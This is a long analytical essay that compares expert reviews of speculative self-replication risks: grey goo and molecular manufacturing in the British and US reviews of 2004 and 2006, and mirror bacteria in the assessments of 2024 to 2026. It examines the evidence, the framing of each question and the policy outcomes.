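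The working group also noted that the living cell is the only known self-replicating machine of this size. Drexler used the same fact to support his case, since cells prove that molecular machinery can copy itself. Both sides were partly right. Cells show that replication is possible with soft materials in water, after billions of years of evolution, but they don't show whether a mechanical version made of diamond would work.

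These arguments made it reasonable to expect no mechanical replicator for many years, but they did not show that one was impossible. Anthony Seaton, the working group's specialist in occupational medicine, recalled five years later that its physicists had been able to deal with grey goo "from first principles". This overstates what the physicists had shown. First principles can rule out a perpetual motion machine because it would break the laws of physics, but Rees, Jones and Drexler all thought that those laws allowed a mechanical replicator.

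John Ryan, a physicist in the group, noted in *Nanotechnology* (Ryan, 2004) that the report distinguished between no evidence of risk and evidence of no risk. He was writing about the health effects of nanoparticles. The group asked for research to fill that gap in evidence, but asked for none on replicators. The difference is defensible because factories were already making nanoparticles, but the group could have explained it.

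### What the annex left open

In Annex D, the working group judged whether mechanical replicators were feasible but did not examine what they would do if someone built them. The group had shown only that the prospect was remote, so the consequences still mattered, as they did for Kent in the collider debate.

The group did not say how long the "foreseeable future" was, although its terms of reference had invited it to estimate timescales. Jones was more specific, judging it unrealistic to expect, within 20 years and probably for much longer, a synthetic life form better adapted to the Earth than natural life.

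The group also did not say what development should prompt a new review. It could have chosen, for example, a machine that builds a working copy of its own arm, or a tool that places thousands of atoms in a row without human correction. Without a review date or such a trigger, nobody had a duty to check whether the conclusion was still sound. Nobody has built a mechanical replicator since, so the forecast has held up. Two years later, an American committee took up the wider question of whether molecular manufacturing was possible at all.

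### If the machines worked

In April 2000, Robert Freitas had already calculated how fast a replicator able to eat living things could destroy them if someone built one. He worked for Zyvex, a Texas company founded to develop molecular manufacturing, so he had an interest in the field's reputation.

Freitas's smallest plausible machine had 70 million atoms and took about 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing slowed the copying, one machine would need about 110 doublings, or roughly three hours, to turn the carbon in all living things into copies of itself. He then looked for things that would slow the process.

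Travel time would limit how fast the machines could spread. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single site, six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites, and 40 minutes from a million. Distance therefore offers some protection against an accident in one laboratory, but little against a deliberate attack launched from many sites. A shortage of sulphur could also slow the machines. The designs of the time contained much more sulphur than living things do, and waiting for enough of it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long to build, though a designer might avoid this by using less sulphur.

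Heat is the limit on which Freitas relied most. Eating the living world would release so much energy that the Earth would warm until it radiated the extra heat into space. For the final doubling, which consumes the most, he calculated:

shortest time = energy released ÷ (heat the Earth radiates − sunlight it absorbs)

Living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, the process would release 5 × 10²³ joules of heat. An Earth 4°C warmer would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it received from the Sun, so the process would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. A faster process would make the Earth hotter.

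| Average temperature of the Earth's surface | Shortest time at 100 MJ per kg | Shortest time at 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C above normal | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C above normal | 4 months | 3 hours |
| Boiling point of water | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas thought 100 megajoules realistic because such versatile machines would be hard to make efficient. The lower figure is a theoretical minimum that Drexler had suggested, and Freitas knew of no design that could reach it. But the reassuring result depends heavily on this choice, since machines a thousand times more efficient would shorten the 20 months to less than a day.

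Freitas concluded that in every scenario he examined, careful monitoring could probably detect the machines early enough for defenders to respond. Satellites could pick up the heat of a fast outbreak, but finding a slow one, or machines that grew on bare rock, could require direct sampling on the ground. His own figures give less reason for confidence about what he called grey dust, airborne machines that would build themselves from carbon dioxide and sunlight. They could go from blocking 1% of sunlight, about the least that existing instruments could detect, to blocking all of it in three and a half hours. More sensitive dust monitors might give an earlier warning. As a defence, he proposed that some 4 × 10²² robots carry a net of carbon fibres covering the planet down through the air. Making these robots would require mastery of molecular manufacturing, so the plan would be useless if the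 attackers achieved it first.

Freitas considered an accidental outbreak highly unlikely, because a machine that could digest every kind of living thing would take long and deliberate work to build. He still recommended an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves, along with satellite monitoring and research on defences. The British academies thought the machines too remote to need any such measures. The two conclusions are compatible, because if the academies were right, a moratorium would hardly have affected anyone's work.

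### The desktop factory

Seven weeks before the academies reported, Drexler himself published a paper that made grey goo look less likely. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, written with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-floating replicators. According to the Institute of Physics' press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the paper proposed simple robot arms fixed inside a factory, as on an assembly line. An arm taken out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. The factory would be about as mobile as a desktop printer and would need purified raw materials.

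Some newspapers presented this as a retraction, and one reported Drexler as saying that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology. Drexler (2004) complained about this coverage in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. He called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" because manufacturers would have no reason to do the difficult work of building a runaway replicator, but he repeated that one was physically possible. He wished he had described desktop factories sooner and chosen a less catchy name.

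Phoenix and Drexler were more worried that a factory of this kind could produce huge quantities of powerful weapons and start an arms race. If their argument is right, there is no commercial reason to build a free-living replicator, so an accident is much less likely. The argument is much less reassuring about people who want to cause harm, as Phoenix acknowledged when he said that runaway replication would have to be deliberate. Annex D, which dealt with mechanical replicators, did not cover weapons that cannot copy themselves.

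### Green goo

The ETC Group objected that the working group had looked at the wrong kind of replicator. In 2003, ETC had warned about "green goo", meaning engineered organisms that multiply out of control. Its evidence included a poliovirus that researchers had built from the virus's published genetic sequence, and a project by Craig Venter and Hamilton Smith to make a new microbe with a minimal set of genes. ETC asked why anyone would build a mechanical replicator when living ones were cheap and available everywhere.

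*UK Report* (2004), which the campaign organisation ETC Group published on the same day as the academies' report, argued that the working group had treated nanotechnology and genetic modification as separate fields. According to ETC Group, this allowed the working group to dismiss self-replication as irrelevant, even though it acknowledged elsewhere that hybrids of biological and mechanical parts were coming. ETC Group also called it naïve to place the effects of combining nanotechnology with biology more than ten years away, as the working group had.

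The objection identifies a real gap. A bacterium has already overcome the difficulties with fingers, fuel and jostling. The working group had described the cell as the only known replicator, and could have asked what would happen if people redesigned one. But the ETC Group exaggerated how close the danger was. When a German team nearly made molecules that copy themselves, the ETC Group declared that the destruction of the living world had come "a little closer". An organism that can replicate must still compete with others and survive their attacks, which the laboratory bacteria of the Asilomar debate mostly could not do. Twenty years later, biologists began to treat one kind of engineered replicator, the mirror bacterium, as a serious concern.

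### The concern the academies put first

The working group was much more worried about manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes, which were already in use. Inhaled nanoparticles can enter the bloodstream and reach the brain, and nobody knew whether this was harmful. Seaton explained that the group had compared carbon nanotubes with asbestos fibres and rounder particles with air pollution. There were decades of medical evidence on asbestos and air pollution, but nothing comparable for grey goo.

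The group therefore recommended that regulators treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance. Consumer products should list nanoparticles among their ingredients, after a full safety assessment. Factories and laboratories should treat them as hazardous, and nobody should release free nanoparticles into the environment, even to clean up pollution, until researchers had studied the effects. The group rejected a general moratorium but wanted a new research centre. The Royal Society's announcement of the report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), stressed the immediate need for this research and did not mention grey goo in its summary. Even the ETC Group praised the recommendations on nanoparticles, although it asked what would happen to products already on sale.

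Lord Sainsbury promised a formal reply by the end of 2004, and HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering report* appeared in 2005. For the fifth anniversary of the academies' report, the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009) collected the opinions of scientists, campaigners and companies. Andrew Maynard, who had worked on nanotechnology safety for the US government, called the academies' report a clear voice of reason and credited it with much of the later safety research. But in 2009 Britain still had no dedicated research centre, and funders had neglected the recommended work on nanotubes. The academies had also wanted to prohibit the release of free nanoparticles to clean soil and groundwater, but people were doing this at 45 sites worldwide.

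Seaton thought the report had calmed a dispute that could have become as bitter as the one over genetically modified crops. He was less troubled by the lack of research funding. He wrote that a panel on one subject will always ask for more research on it without comparing it with the other things a medical funder must pay for, and he ranked nanoparticles well below pandemics and air pollution. As of 2009, neither he nor Maynard knew of anyone harmed by engineered nanomaterials. The comparison with asbestos still proved useful, because in 2008 a team that included both men reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused asbestos-like inflammation, while short or tangled ones did not.

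## Molecular manufacturing: the US review of 2006

In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council considered molecular manufacturing with much the same evidence as the British academies, but reached a different conclusion. The British working group had heard no evidence that anyone would build mechanical replicators in the foreseeable future. The US committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict what machines of this general kind would be able to do. Congress, which ordered the study in Public Law 108-153, had asked only about the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly", a different and much easier subject than the feasibility of such machines.

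In self-assembly, molecules in a fluid collide at random and stick where they fit. Ice crystals form this way, and so does the bacterial ribosome, whose roughly 55 proteins and several pieces of RNA will join up in a test tube. The molecules' shapes determine the result, so nothing has to steer them. Drexler had instead proposed machines that would carry each reactive molecule to a chosen place.

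### How the question changed

The original question was about Drexler's proposal. In May 2003 the House science committee approved the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2003), which had a section headed "study on molecular manufacturing". The section required a study of whether "the manufacture of materials and devices at the molecular scale" was technically feasible. The reviewers were to describe the state of the technology, identify the main barriers and, "insofar as possible", reach a consensus on feasibility. If they thought it feasible, they also had to estimate when it might be possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda. A second study, on safe nanotechnology, would cover self-replicating machines and their release into nature. The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19 (NIH, *Nanotechnology Research and Development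 Act of 2003*).

Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute and an advocate of molecular manufacturing, had discussed the subject at a House Science Committee hearing that April, according to the committee's summary.

The American Institute of Physics reported that the Senate committee's bill would set up two research centres in place of the House bill's two studies. A federal official told the blog Nanobot (2003) that by 30 October 2003 a new Senate draft included studies of both "molecular self-assembly" and self-replicating machines. This wording therefore entered the bill between May and the end of October.

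A trade association, the NanoBusiness Alliance, took credit for the change. Semiconductor Digest's column *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* relates an account by the alliance's Nathan Tinker. He said that its leaders had told Senator John McCain's staff that autumn that the House bill contained a troublesome section on molecular manufacturing and self-replicating machines. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* (molecular nanotechnology, another name for Drexler's proposal) reprints spokesman Mark Modzelewski's explanation that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". His claim about Congress is hard to reconcile with the debate on the bill, in which, as The New Atlantis pointed out, members of both parties praised the prospect of building things atom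 by atom.

The timing fits the alliance's account, but that account comes from the lobbyists themselves and doesn't establish who wrote the new words or whether the lobbying was decisive. The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* shows that the final law kept the House's sentence about manufacturing at the molecular scale and inserted "molecular self-assembly for" in front of it. The law dropped the references to barriers, a timeframe and a research agenda, along with the request for a consensus. It kept the study of self-replicating machines but replaced "safe" with "responsible".

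Chemists were already using self-assembly, so the new question was odd. Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce* (2003) reprints a trade newsletter's mockery of the change. The newsletter added that even sceptics had thought it fair to let the advocates make their case. Rawstern (2003) warned in a commentary on the website Nanotechnology Now that the two terms were similar enough to fool people.

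### The committee and its workshop

The committee's main task was to review the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinated about $1.1 billion a year of federal research. Self-assembly took up one short chapter in a report of about 200 pages. James Williams of Ohio State University chaired the committee, whose 23 members included industrial researchers, a business economist, a lawyer and someone from a church in California. One member, Peter Diamandis of the X Prize Foundation, also sat on the Foresight Institute's board.

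The committee held a workshop on the subject in Washington from 9 to 11 February 2005. Drexler gave the overview talk and spoke again in a session on theory, but Smalley was not on the programme. At least six of the 18 speakers, including Ralph Merkle and Chris Phoenix, worked for organisations that promoted molecular manufacturing or had long argued for it themselves. Others had relevant laboratory experience, including Don Eigler of IBM, who had pioneered moving single atoms, and Ned Seeman of New York University, who had founded the field of building with DNA. The NanoBusiness Alliance also sent a speaker.

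With help from the participants, the committee first split its task into materials and devices. A lump of brass is a material, while a brass door lock is a device because its parts have different functions. After further discussion, the committee decided to also address the broader question of whether people could make systems that build complex, many-part products with molecular precision. This brought back much of what Congress had taken out. If the committee had answered only the official question, which it could have done in a page or two, readers might have taken its "yes" as an endorsement of Drexler's machines or its silence about them as a rejection.

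### Why self-assembly is not enough

The committee found self-assembly feasible for simple devices, such as medical sensors, and for materials, since manufacturers already made complex membranes this way. It did not expect self-assembly alone to produce very complex objects, because the process has no way to correct mistakes. The random thermal motion that brings the parts together sometimes leaves one in the wrong place. Cooling the mixture reduces these errors but soon makes assembly too slow.

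If each part has a probability p of going wrong, a single error ruins the product, and the errors are independent, then the share of products with n parts that come out right is

yield = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

A product with 10,000 parts and an error rate of 1 in 1,000 contains ten errors on average. The yield, or share of products with no errors, is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, about 1 in 22,000.

| Number of parts | Yield with 1 error in 1,000 | Yield with 1 error in 100,000 |
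|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 90% |

Factories and cells avoid this problem partly by sorting and checking as they go. Suppose a manufacturer builds the 10,000-part product from modules of 100 parts each, still with 1 error in 1,000. About 90% of the modules will be sound. If the manufacturer can detect and discard the rest, then joins 100 good modules at the same error rate, about 90% of the finished products will be sound, compared with 1 in 22,000 without the check.

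The error argument is therefore a limit on simple self-assembly, not an objection to molecular manufacturing. It may even help Drexler's case, since it shows why a complex product needs something to position and check its parts. Drexler's machines would still need extremely low error rates. His first design had about 150 million atoms. If any misplaced atom were fatal, a 90% yield would allow only about one error in 1.4 billion placements.

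### Calculations about tools that do not exist

On the broader question, the committee looked at two existing technologies. One was lithography, the process that prints circuits on silicon chips. Factories were then printing wires 90 nanometres wide. The committee calculated that if the smallest feature kept halving about every five years, industry would reach atomic scale in about 40 years, though it listed several reasons why the trend might stop. Laboratory researchers had already used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image and move single atoms, to remove hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and put phosphorus atoms in the gaps. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to lithography at this scale, but it saw "a vast gulf" between such slow experiments and mass production.

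The other was biology. Researchers had redesigned proteins to detect explosives and had fitted a protein motor with a chemical switch that stopped and restarted it. Many biotechnologists expected modified biological machinery to become the basis of future manufacturing.

To make large objects cheaply, Drexler's proposed machines would have to work very fast, with very few errors and almost no wasted energy. Drexler had published technical arguments that they could. The National Research Council committee accepted that these arguments used established science and did not claim to have found a mistake in them, but it objected that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. The tools needed to build the structures did not exist, and neither did the tools needed to build those tools. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable once it existed, but not how to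 make it.

The committee placed this work in a tradition of visionary engineering analysis, outside conventional science and engineering. Its other examples of that tradition were Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket and recent studies of space elevators.

The panel concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that molecular manufacturing systems could eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It also could not say which line of research was most likely to lead to such systems. It thought funding should go to researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the abstract models. Good first projects, in its view, would identify the critical early experiments or prove a principle that was valuable in itself.

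This was a reasonable answer to the broader question, but the change in the charge still mattered. The House bill would have required the committee to discuss a timeframe if it found molecular manufacturing feasible. The final law did not, and the committee gave no timeframe apart from the 40-year extrapolation for lithography. Under the House wording, the committee might well have reached the same conclusion, since experiments would still have been lacking, but it would have been harder to deal with the matter in a few pages.

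### The replicators that Congress did ask about

The committee answered a question that Congress had removed, but left out one about self-replicating machines that Congress had kept. Its statement of task listed "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" and their release in natural environments among the subjects of the study on responsible development. The chapter on that study covers the toxicity of nanomaterials, worker safety, regulation and public engagement. Neither that chapter nor the one on self-assembly assesses runaway replication. The subject comes up in an appendix of workshop talks, where one speaker reported that 706 Americans surveyed were less concerned about self-replicating robots than about any other risk the survey covered.

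In the preface, the National Research Council committee said it had set aside futuristic topics, such as the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence, to address "potential real risks rather than perceived risks". It did not mention replicators by name. Its reasoning is hard to reconcile with the chapter on self-assembly, because if nobody can predict what molecular machines will be able to do, nobody can yet say that the danger from them is merely perceived. The committee could have replied that safety standards are pointless for a machine nobody knows how to design. That would justify having no standards, but it would not settle what to watch for. The British annex had at least given reasons for thinking replicators remote.

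### Two readings of the same pages

Advocates were pleased. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the Foresight Institute judged the result "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC", guessed that Diamandis had played a large part in it, and called for federal funding to follow. The headline makes the advice sound firmer than it was, because the committee made formal recommendations on funding, education and the safety of nanomaterials, but none on molecular manufacturing. Sceptics could find as much support in the same few pages as advocates did.

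| What the committee wrote | What an advocate can take from it | What a sceptic can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's arguments use accepted science but describe tools that do not exist | The committee reported no error in the physics | Nobody knows how to build the first machine |
| The work resembles early rocket theory and studies of space elevators | Rockets later reached space | Nobody has built a space elevator |
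| Nobody can reliably predict the attainable performance | The question is open, so dismissing it is premature | Promises of fast, cheap factories have no experimental support |
| Funding should go to people who can produce demonstrations | The government should pay for the first steps | The government should not pay for more theory alone |

The readings are mostly compatible. They differ over who has to prove what, and the committee did not settle that.

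### Twenty years later

Advocates mostly did not get the money they had hoped for. The federal nanotechnology programme grew to about $2 billion a year but never made molecular manufacturing a major goal. Smaller efforts followed. In 2007 the Foresight Institute and Battelle, a research organisation that manages several national laboratories, published a roadmap towards machines that build to atomic specifications. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded work on fabrication with microscope tips. In Britain, a research council funded Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham to test reactions that Freitas and Merkle had proposed for building with diamond. His group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms mechanically but did not build diamond structures. The US Department of Energy held a workshop on atomically precise manufacturing in 2015.

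Researchers have become much better at placing individual atoms. In 2012 an Australian team used the hydrogen technique that the committee had described to make a transistor from a single phosphorus atom, and in 2022 the same group built a small circuit with atomic precision. In 2018 a team at the University of Alberta showed how to replace hydrogen atoms that the microscope's tip had removed by mistake, a simple form of the error correction that self-assembly lacks. Others have since used an inverted form of the scanning tunnelling microscope to press reactive molecules against chosen sites, adding and removing material. This is close to the basic step in Drexler's scheme, but it is still a laboratory procedure on a tiny area, and nobody has used it to build a machine that can build other things.

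Self-assembly advanced further. In March 2006, the year of the report, Paul Rothemund of Caltech published DNA origami, a method in which about 200 short strands fold one long strand of DNA into a chosen shape. By 2017 Peng Yin's group at Harvard had made blocks from about 10,000 different pieces of DNA, and one from about 30,000. The arithmetic above applies to products that one misplaced part would ruin, such as a gearbox. A DNA block can lack some of its pieces and still keep its shape, so these results don't contradict the calculation.

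The biological route has also advanced. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. Chemists have also made small artificial machines that work somewhat like ribosomes. In 2013, David Leigh's laboratory in Manchester made one that joined amino acids in a set order but took hours to form each bond. A natural ribosome forms many bonds a second, and Drexler had assumed an assembler would perform a million steps a second.

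Even the committee's rough extrapolation for lithography has held up. Halving 90 nanometres every five years gives about 6 nanometres in 2026, and the most advanced machines can print lines about 8 nanometres wide.

Both panels' statements have therefore held up, but they deserve different kinds of credit. The British group's "not in the foreseeable future" was a forecast that a replicator built in 2015 would have refuted. The absence of one counts in the group's favour, although less than it would if many well-funded teams had tried and failed. The US panel's "not reliably predictable" described the state of knowledge in 2006, so no later success or failure could refute it. It was useful because the panel named the quantities that someone would have to measure. Researchers now have figures for some isolated steps but none for a working manufacturing system, so the judgement remains largely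 true.

The two answers also have different implications for policy. A minister told that a danger is not foreseeable can drop the question, while one told that it is not predictable has a reason to look again as experiments accumulate. But the law had ordered a "one-time study", so later reviews of the federal programme did not have to return to the question, and the committee did not propose a date or a result that should reopen it.

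## Mirror bacteria: the reviews of 2024 to 2026

A mirror bacterium is a hypothetical bacterium built from molecules of the opposite handedness to those of known life. Nobody has made one. It would be a biological replicator, the kind that the British academies left out of their 2004 judgement on grey goo. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued against creating one, and several institutions have since considered the question.

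### Left hands and right hands

Many molecules are chiral, meaning that they come in two mirror-image forms that, like left and right hands, cannot be turned to match each other. Known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins almost entirely from left-handed ones. Molecules that work together have to fit, and Katarzyna Adamala of the University of Minnesota compared them to hands and gloves in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. For example, an enzyme that cuts ordinary DNA cannot bind to mirror DNA. Some small molecules, such as water and carbon dioxide, are achiral, meaning that they are identical to their mirror images.

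If every chiral molecule in a bacterium were reversed, the resulting mirror bacterium should work as well as the original, provided it had food it could use. Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. But it recognises them largely by the shapes of their molecules, so it might not detect or destroy mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed their host. Outside the body, the viruses and microbes that kill ordinary bacteria might not attack mirror ones. Mirror bacteria could persist in soil and water, travel with infected animals, and repeatedly expose people, animals and plants to infection.

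Mirror bacteria have no natural precedent that could show them to be safe, because evolution works in small steps and could not have reversed all of a cell's molecules at once. The Large Hadron Collider had such a precedent, since cosmic rays had already produced equivalent collisions many times.

### The article and the technical report

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) is a short article in Science that presented the warning alongside a technical report of about 300 pages. No government or academy commissioned the work. The group formed itself and set its own task, so no sponsor could narrow the question, but nobody selected the members for a balance of opinion.

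The group had the range of expertise that the Asilomar conference lacked. Its members' fields include immunology, plant disease, ecology, evolutionary biology and biosecurity, according to JCVI, the research institute founded by one of the authors, Craig Venter. Some had regarded a mirror bacterium as a long-term goal, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some had worked towards one before deciding against it. Like the signatories of the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, they were asking for restraint in their own field. Most were sceptical of the danger at first. When a reporter asked the geneticist George Church about mirror pathogens in 2010, he first answered that they could not infect people, but he signed the 2024 article. Such changes of mind make the warning more credible than one from long-standing opponents of the research, though they don't show that it is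 correct.

The evidence for the feared chain of events is uneven, because experiments have covered mirror molecules and ordinary bacteria but never a mirror cell.

| Link in the chain | What researchers have observed | What Adamala and colleagues infer |
|---|---|---|
| Immune systems miss the bacterium | Mirror proteins resist the enzymes that cut proteins up for display to immune cells, and do not reliably trigger antibodies | A whole mirror bacterium would evade many defences in people and animals, and probably in plants |
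| It enters the body | Ordinary bacteria regularly cross the skin, gut and lungs | Mirror bacteria would cross them too |
| It finds food | Many ordinary bacteria can grow without chiral nutrients | Bodies and many natural environments contain enough achiral nutrients |
| Its natural enemies fail | Viruses that infect bacteria depend on molecules of the usual handedness | These viruses could not infect it, and many predators and natural antibiotics might not work |
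| It spreads and causes mass death | Invasive species with few enemies can spread quickly | It could do the same in many ecosystems and infect a wide range of species |

The inference about viruses is probably the safest, because a virus has to attach to a cell and use the cell's machinery to copy itself. Worldwide spread is the least certain inference, since it depends on all the others and on conditions that vary by habitat.

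Researchers also have to infer how ill an infected person would become. James Smith, a co-author, told a workshop at the National Academies that patients who lack just one important immune pathway often die young, and that a mirror bacterium might evade several pathways at once. The comparison is useful but inexact, because many of the microbes that harm these patients are adapted to living in people. Adamala and colleagues answer that a bacterium facing almost no immune response might not need such adaptations.

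They gave no probability for the catastrophe. They wrote that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, and called their analysis "necessarily uncertain". Michael Kay, another author, said in a statement quoted in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that there was too little information to estimate the risk definitively. The title of The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* goes well beyond the claims in the Science article.

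Multiplying the separate probabilities of the links would not reliably give the missing number, because the links are not independent. The immune system and the predators would both fail because the bacterium's molecules have the wrong handedness. If each failure had a one in two chance, both would happen one time in four if they were unrelated, but one time in two if they always occurred together.

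Nobody has yet created mirror life, so estimates of the time and money needed are expert guesses. Adamala and colleagues thought that nobody would probably be able to make mirror bacteria for ten years or more, and that success would depend on heavy spending and on solving hard technical problems first. The Scientist reported an estimate of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gave a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps turn out to be hard.

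The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to create them. The group did not think containment could solve the problem, because laboratories have accidents and someone else could remove the safeguards from a strain designed to survive only there. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. The expected benefits were also small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways.

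The article had some early effect. According to The Biologist, several American funders confirmed they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, and the authors did not believe anyone was still actively pursuing it.

### The workshop and its sponsor

Eleven of the authors became the advisory committee of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that supports discussion of the risks. Soon after the article appeared, the Fund asked the National Academies to hold a workshop. It took place in Washington on 29 and 30 September 2025 and included 26 presentations. The Academies published the proceedings in 2026.

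The statement of task had seven questions, on the state of the science, its applications, its risks and ways to manage them. The questions covered which methods were suitable for assessing the risks but did not call for an estimate, which a workshop could not have adopted anyway. The National Academies list of "high-level take-aways" is particularly easy to misread because it includes the views of individual participants, which are not findings of the academies. Philip Dawson, a chemist at Scripps Research, held that mirror molecules offer significant benefits and few risks. Karl Thompson of Howard University held that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking. The list doesn't show how many participants agreed with either view.

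A workshop record can still show which questions specialists consider open. Participants wanted to know how quickly an immune system would respond to mirror cells, whether predators could eat them, and whether they could survive in natural environments at all. These questions cover most of the steps by which mirror bacteria could cause a catastrophe. The record also includes arguments, such as one about whether ordinary cost-benefit reasoning applies. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan proposed asking whether a risky experiment would clearly benefit humanity, whether a safer one could answer the same question, and whether researchers could do the work safely. Gerald Epstein of RAND, an American policy research organisation, objected that this was not enough if the risk was "credibly ending multicellular life on Earth". Imperiale agreed that no benefit could justify such a risk,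 but said the framework was meant for the whole field, most of which carries no such danger.

The Fund's sponsorship matters because its advisers had already reached a conclusion. The National Academies acknowledge the Fund's "support in forming the scope" of the project. But the academies disclosed the arrangement, and none of the planning committee's eight members had signed the Science article. The committee gave most of the first day to the science and uses of mirror molecules, and several speakers doubted parts of the case. The Fund's main influence was getting the subject onto the academies' programme. It would be wrong to dismiss the proceedings as the Fund's own opinion or to cite them as the academies' confirmation of its warning.

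Unlike the proceedings, the academies' 2026 consensus report on synthetic cells represents their own position. It covers the biosafety, biosecurity and environmental issues of synthetic cells in general, and mirror life is one of eight cases that the National Academies committee examined. The first case is basic research on how cells move towards chemicals. The last is a mirror microorganism for carbon sequestration, which the committee classed as basic research. Mirror life is therefore at the far end of a range that includes household sensors and gut treatments, where the main issue is how governments should oversee the work.

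Adamala, the first author of the Science article, joined this committee in May 2025. The academies' rules allow members with strong views, and she knows the subject well because she builds synthetic cells. But her membership means that any agreement between the two documents about mirror life is not fully independent.

### UNESCO, Germany and RAND

The British government's science office held a round table on mirror life in January 2025. In a draft report that July, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. This was advice from a committee of experts, not a decision by UNESCO's member states. The legal scholar Alta Charo pointed out at the Washington workshop that no mechanism exists to enforce such a moratorium. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety took a more restrained position, recognising the possible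 risks, supporting further discussion and stressing the medical value of mirror molecules.

RAND addressed policy in the most depth. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that prevention has to come before the first mirror organism exists, because containment might become impossible as soon as an experiment succeeds. They want the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and to work openly with China and other scientific powers. They think secrecy would be unworkable and could start the competition it was meant to prevent. In a companion paper, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) note that governments have not yet set out any policy response.

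Kalra and colleagues took the expert assessment seriously and treated the possibility of disaster as reason enough to plan, without setting out to retest the biology. One of them, Matthew Nicotra, had also signed the Science article. UNESCO's committee, the German committee and RAND were all responding to the same 2024 analysis, so their concern doesn't count as three further confirmations of it. Critics of the analysis have tested it more independently.

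### Would it starve?

The most developed objection is ecological. Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues, in *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, a preprint from 2026, modelled competition between natural and mirror microbes for nutrients of the usual handedness, mirror-image nutrients and achiral nutrients, which have no handedness. Both kinds of microbe compete for the achiral nutrients, but natural microbes can also use those of the usual handedness, while mirror microbes have only the mirror-image ones, which are rare. In most of the models the mirror microbes therefore die out. The first version of *Ecological constraints to mirror life* concluded that their widespread establishment was "highly unlikely". Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* introduced the work as suggesting that natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild.

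Six biologists and risk researchers, all of them authors of the technical report, replied in July 2026. Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life*”, pointed out that the models that rule out invasion assume natural and mirror microbes die at the same rate. The whole concern is that they would not. A population grows if

growth rate > deaths from natural enemies + deaths from other causes

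Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond grow at a rate of 1.0 per day. Viruses and predators kill them at 0.7 per day and other causes at 0.3, so their numbers are steady. A mirror bacterium short of food might grow at only 0.4 per day, but if it escaped every natural enemy it would die at 0.3, and its numbers would double about once a week. In a second pond, where natural enemies and other causes each killed ordinary bacteria at 0.5 per day, the same mirror bacterium would die out. These figures are invented, but they show why the outcome can differ between ponds.

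When Pla-Mauri and colleagues did include a predator that ate only natural microbes, mirror microbes could invade. They thought this applied mainly to ecosystems that were already degraded or had unusually strong predation. Agashe and colleagues replied that viruses, predators and rival microbes are often the main causes of bacterial death in surface waters and living soils, and that other models in the preprint's supplement also allowed invasion. They added that infected animals could keep reintroducing the bacteria to places where they could not survive permanently.

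The reply is right about what the models show. The preprint *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) had already softened its position by the end of June, when its abstract said only that mirror life "might face severe limitations" and no longer called its establishment highly unlikely. But the reply shows only that the outcome of an invasion depends on how much food a mirror bacterium would lose and how many deaths it would avoid, not that an invasion would succeed. Nobody has measured either quantity for a mirror organism.

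Pla-Mauri and colleagues also observed that nobody has found a "shadow biosphere" of life with a different biochemistry, which might mean that such life cannot compete. Agashe and colleagues thought a simpler explanation was that evolution had no way to reach such a biochemistry. Both sides agree that a diverse ecosystem can resist invaders, although species do invade diverse places such as the tropics.

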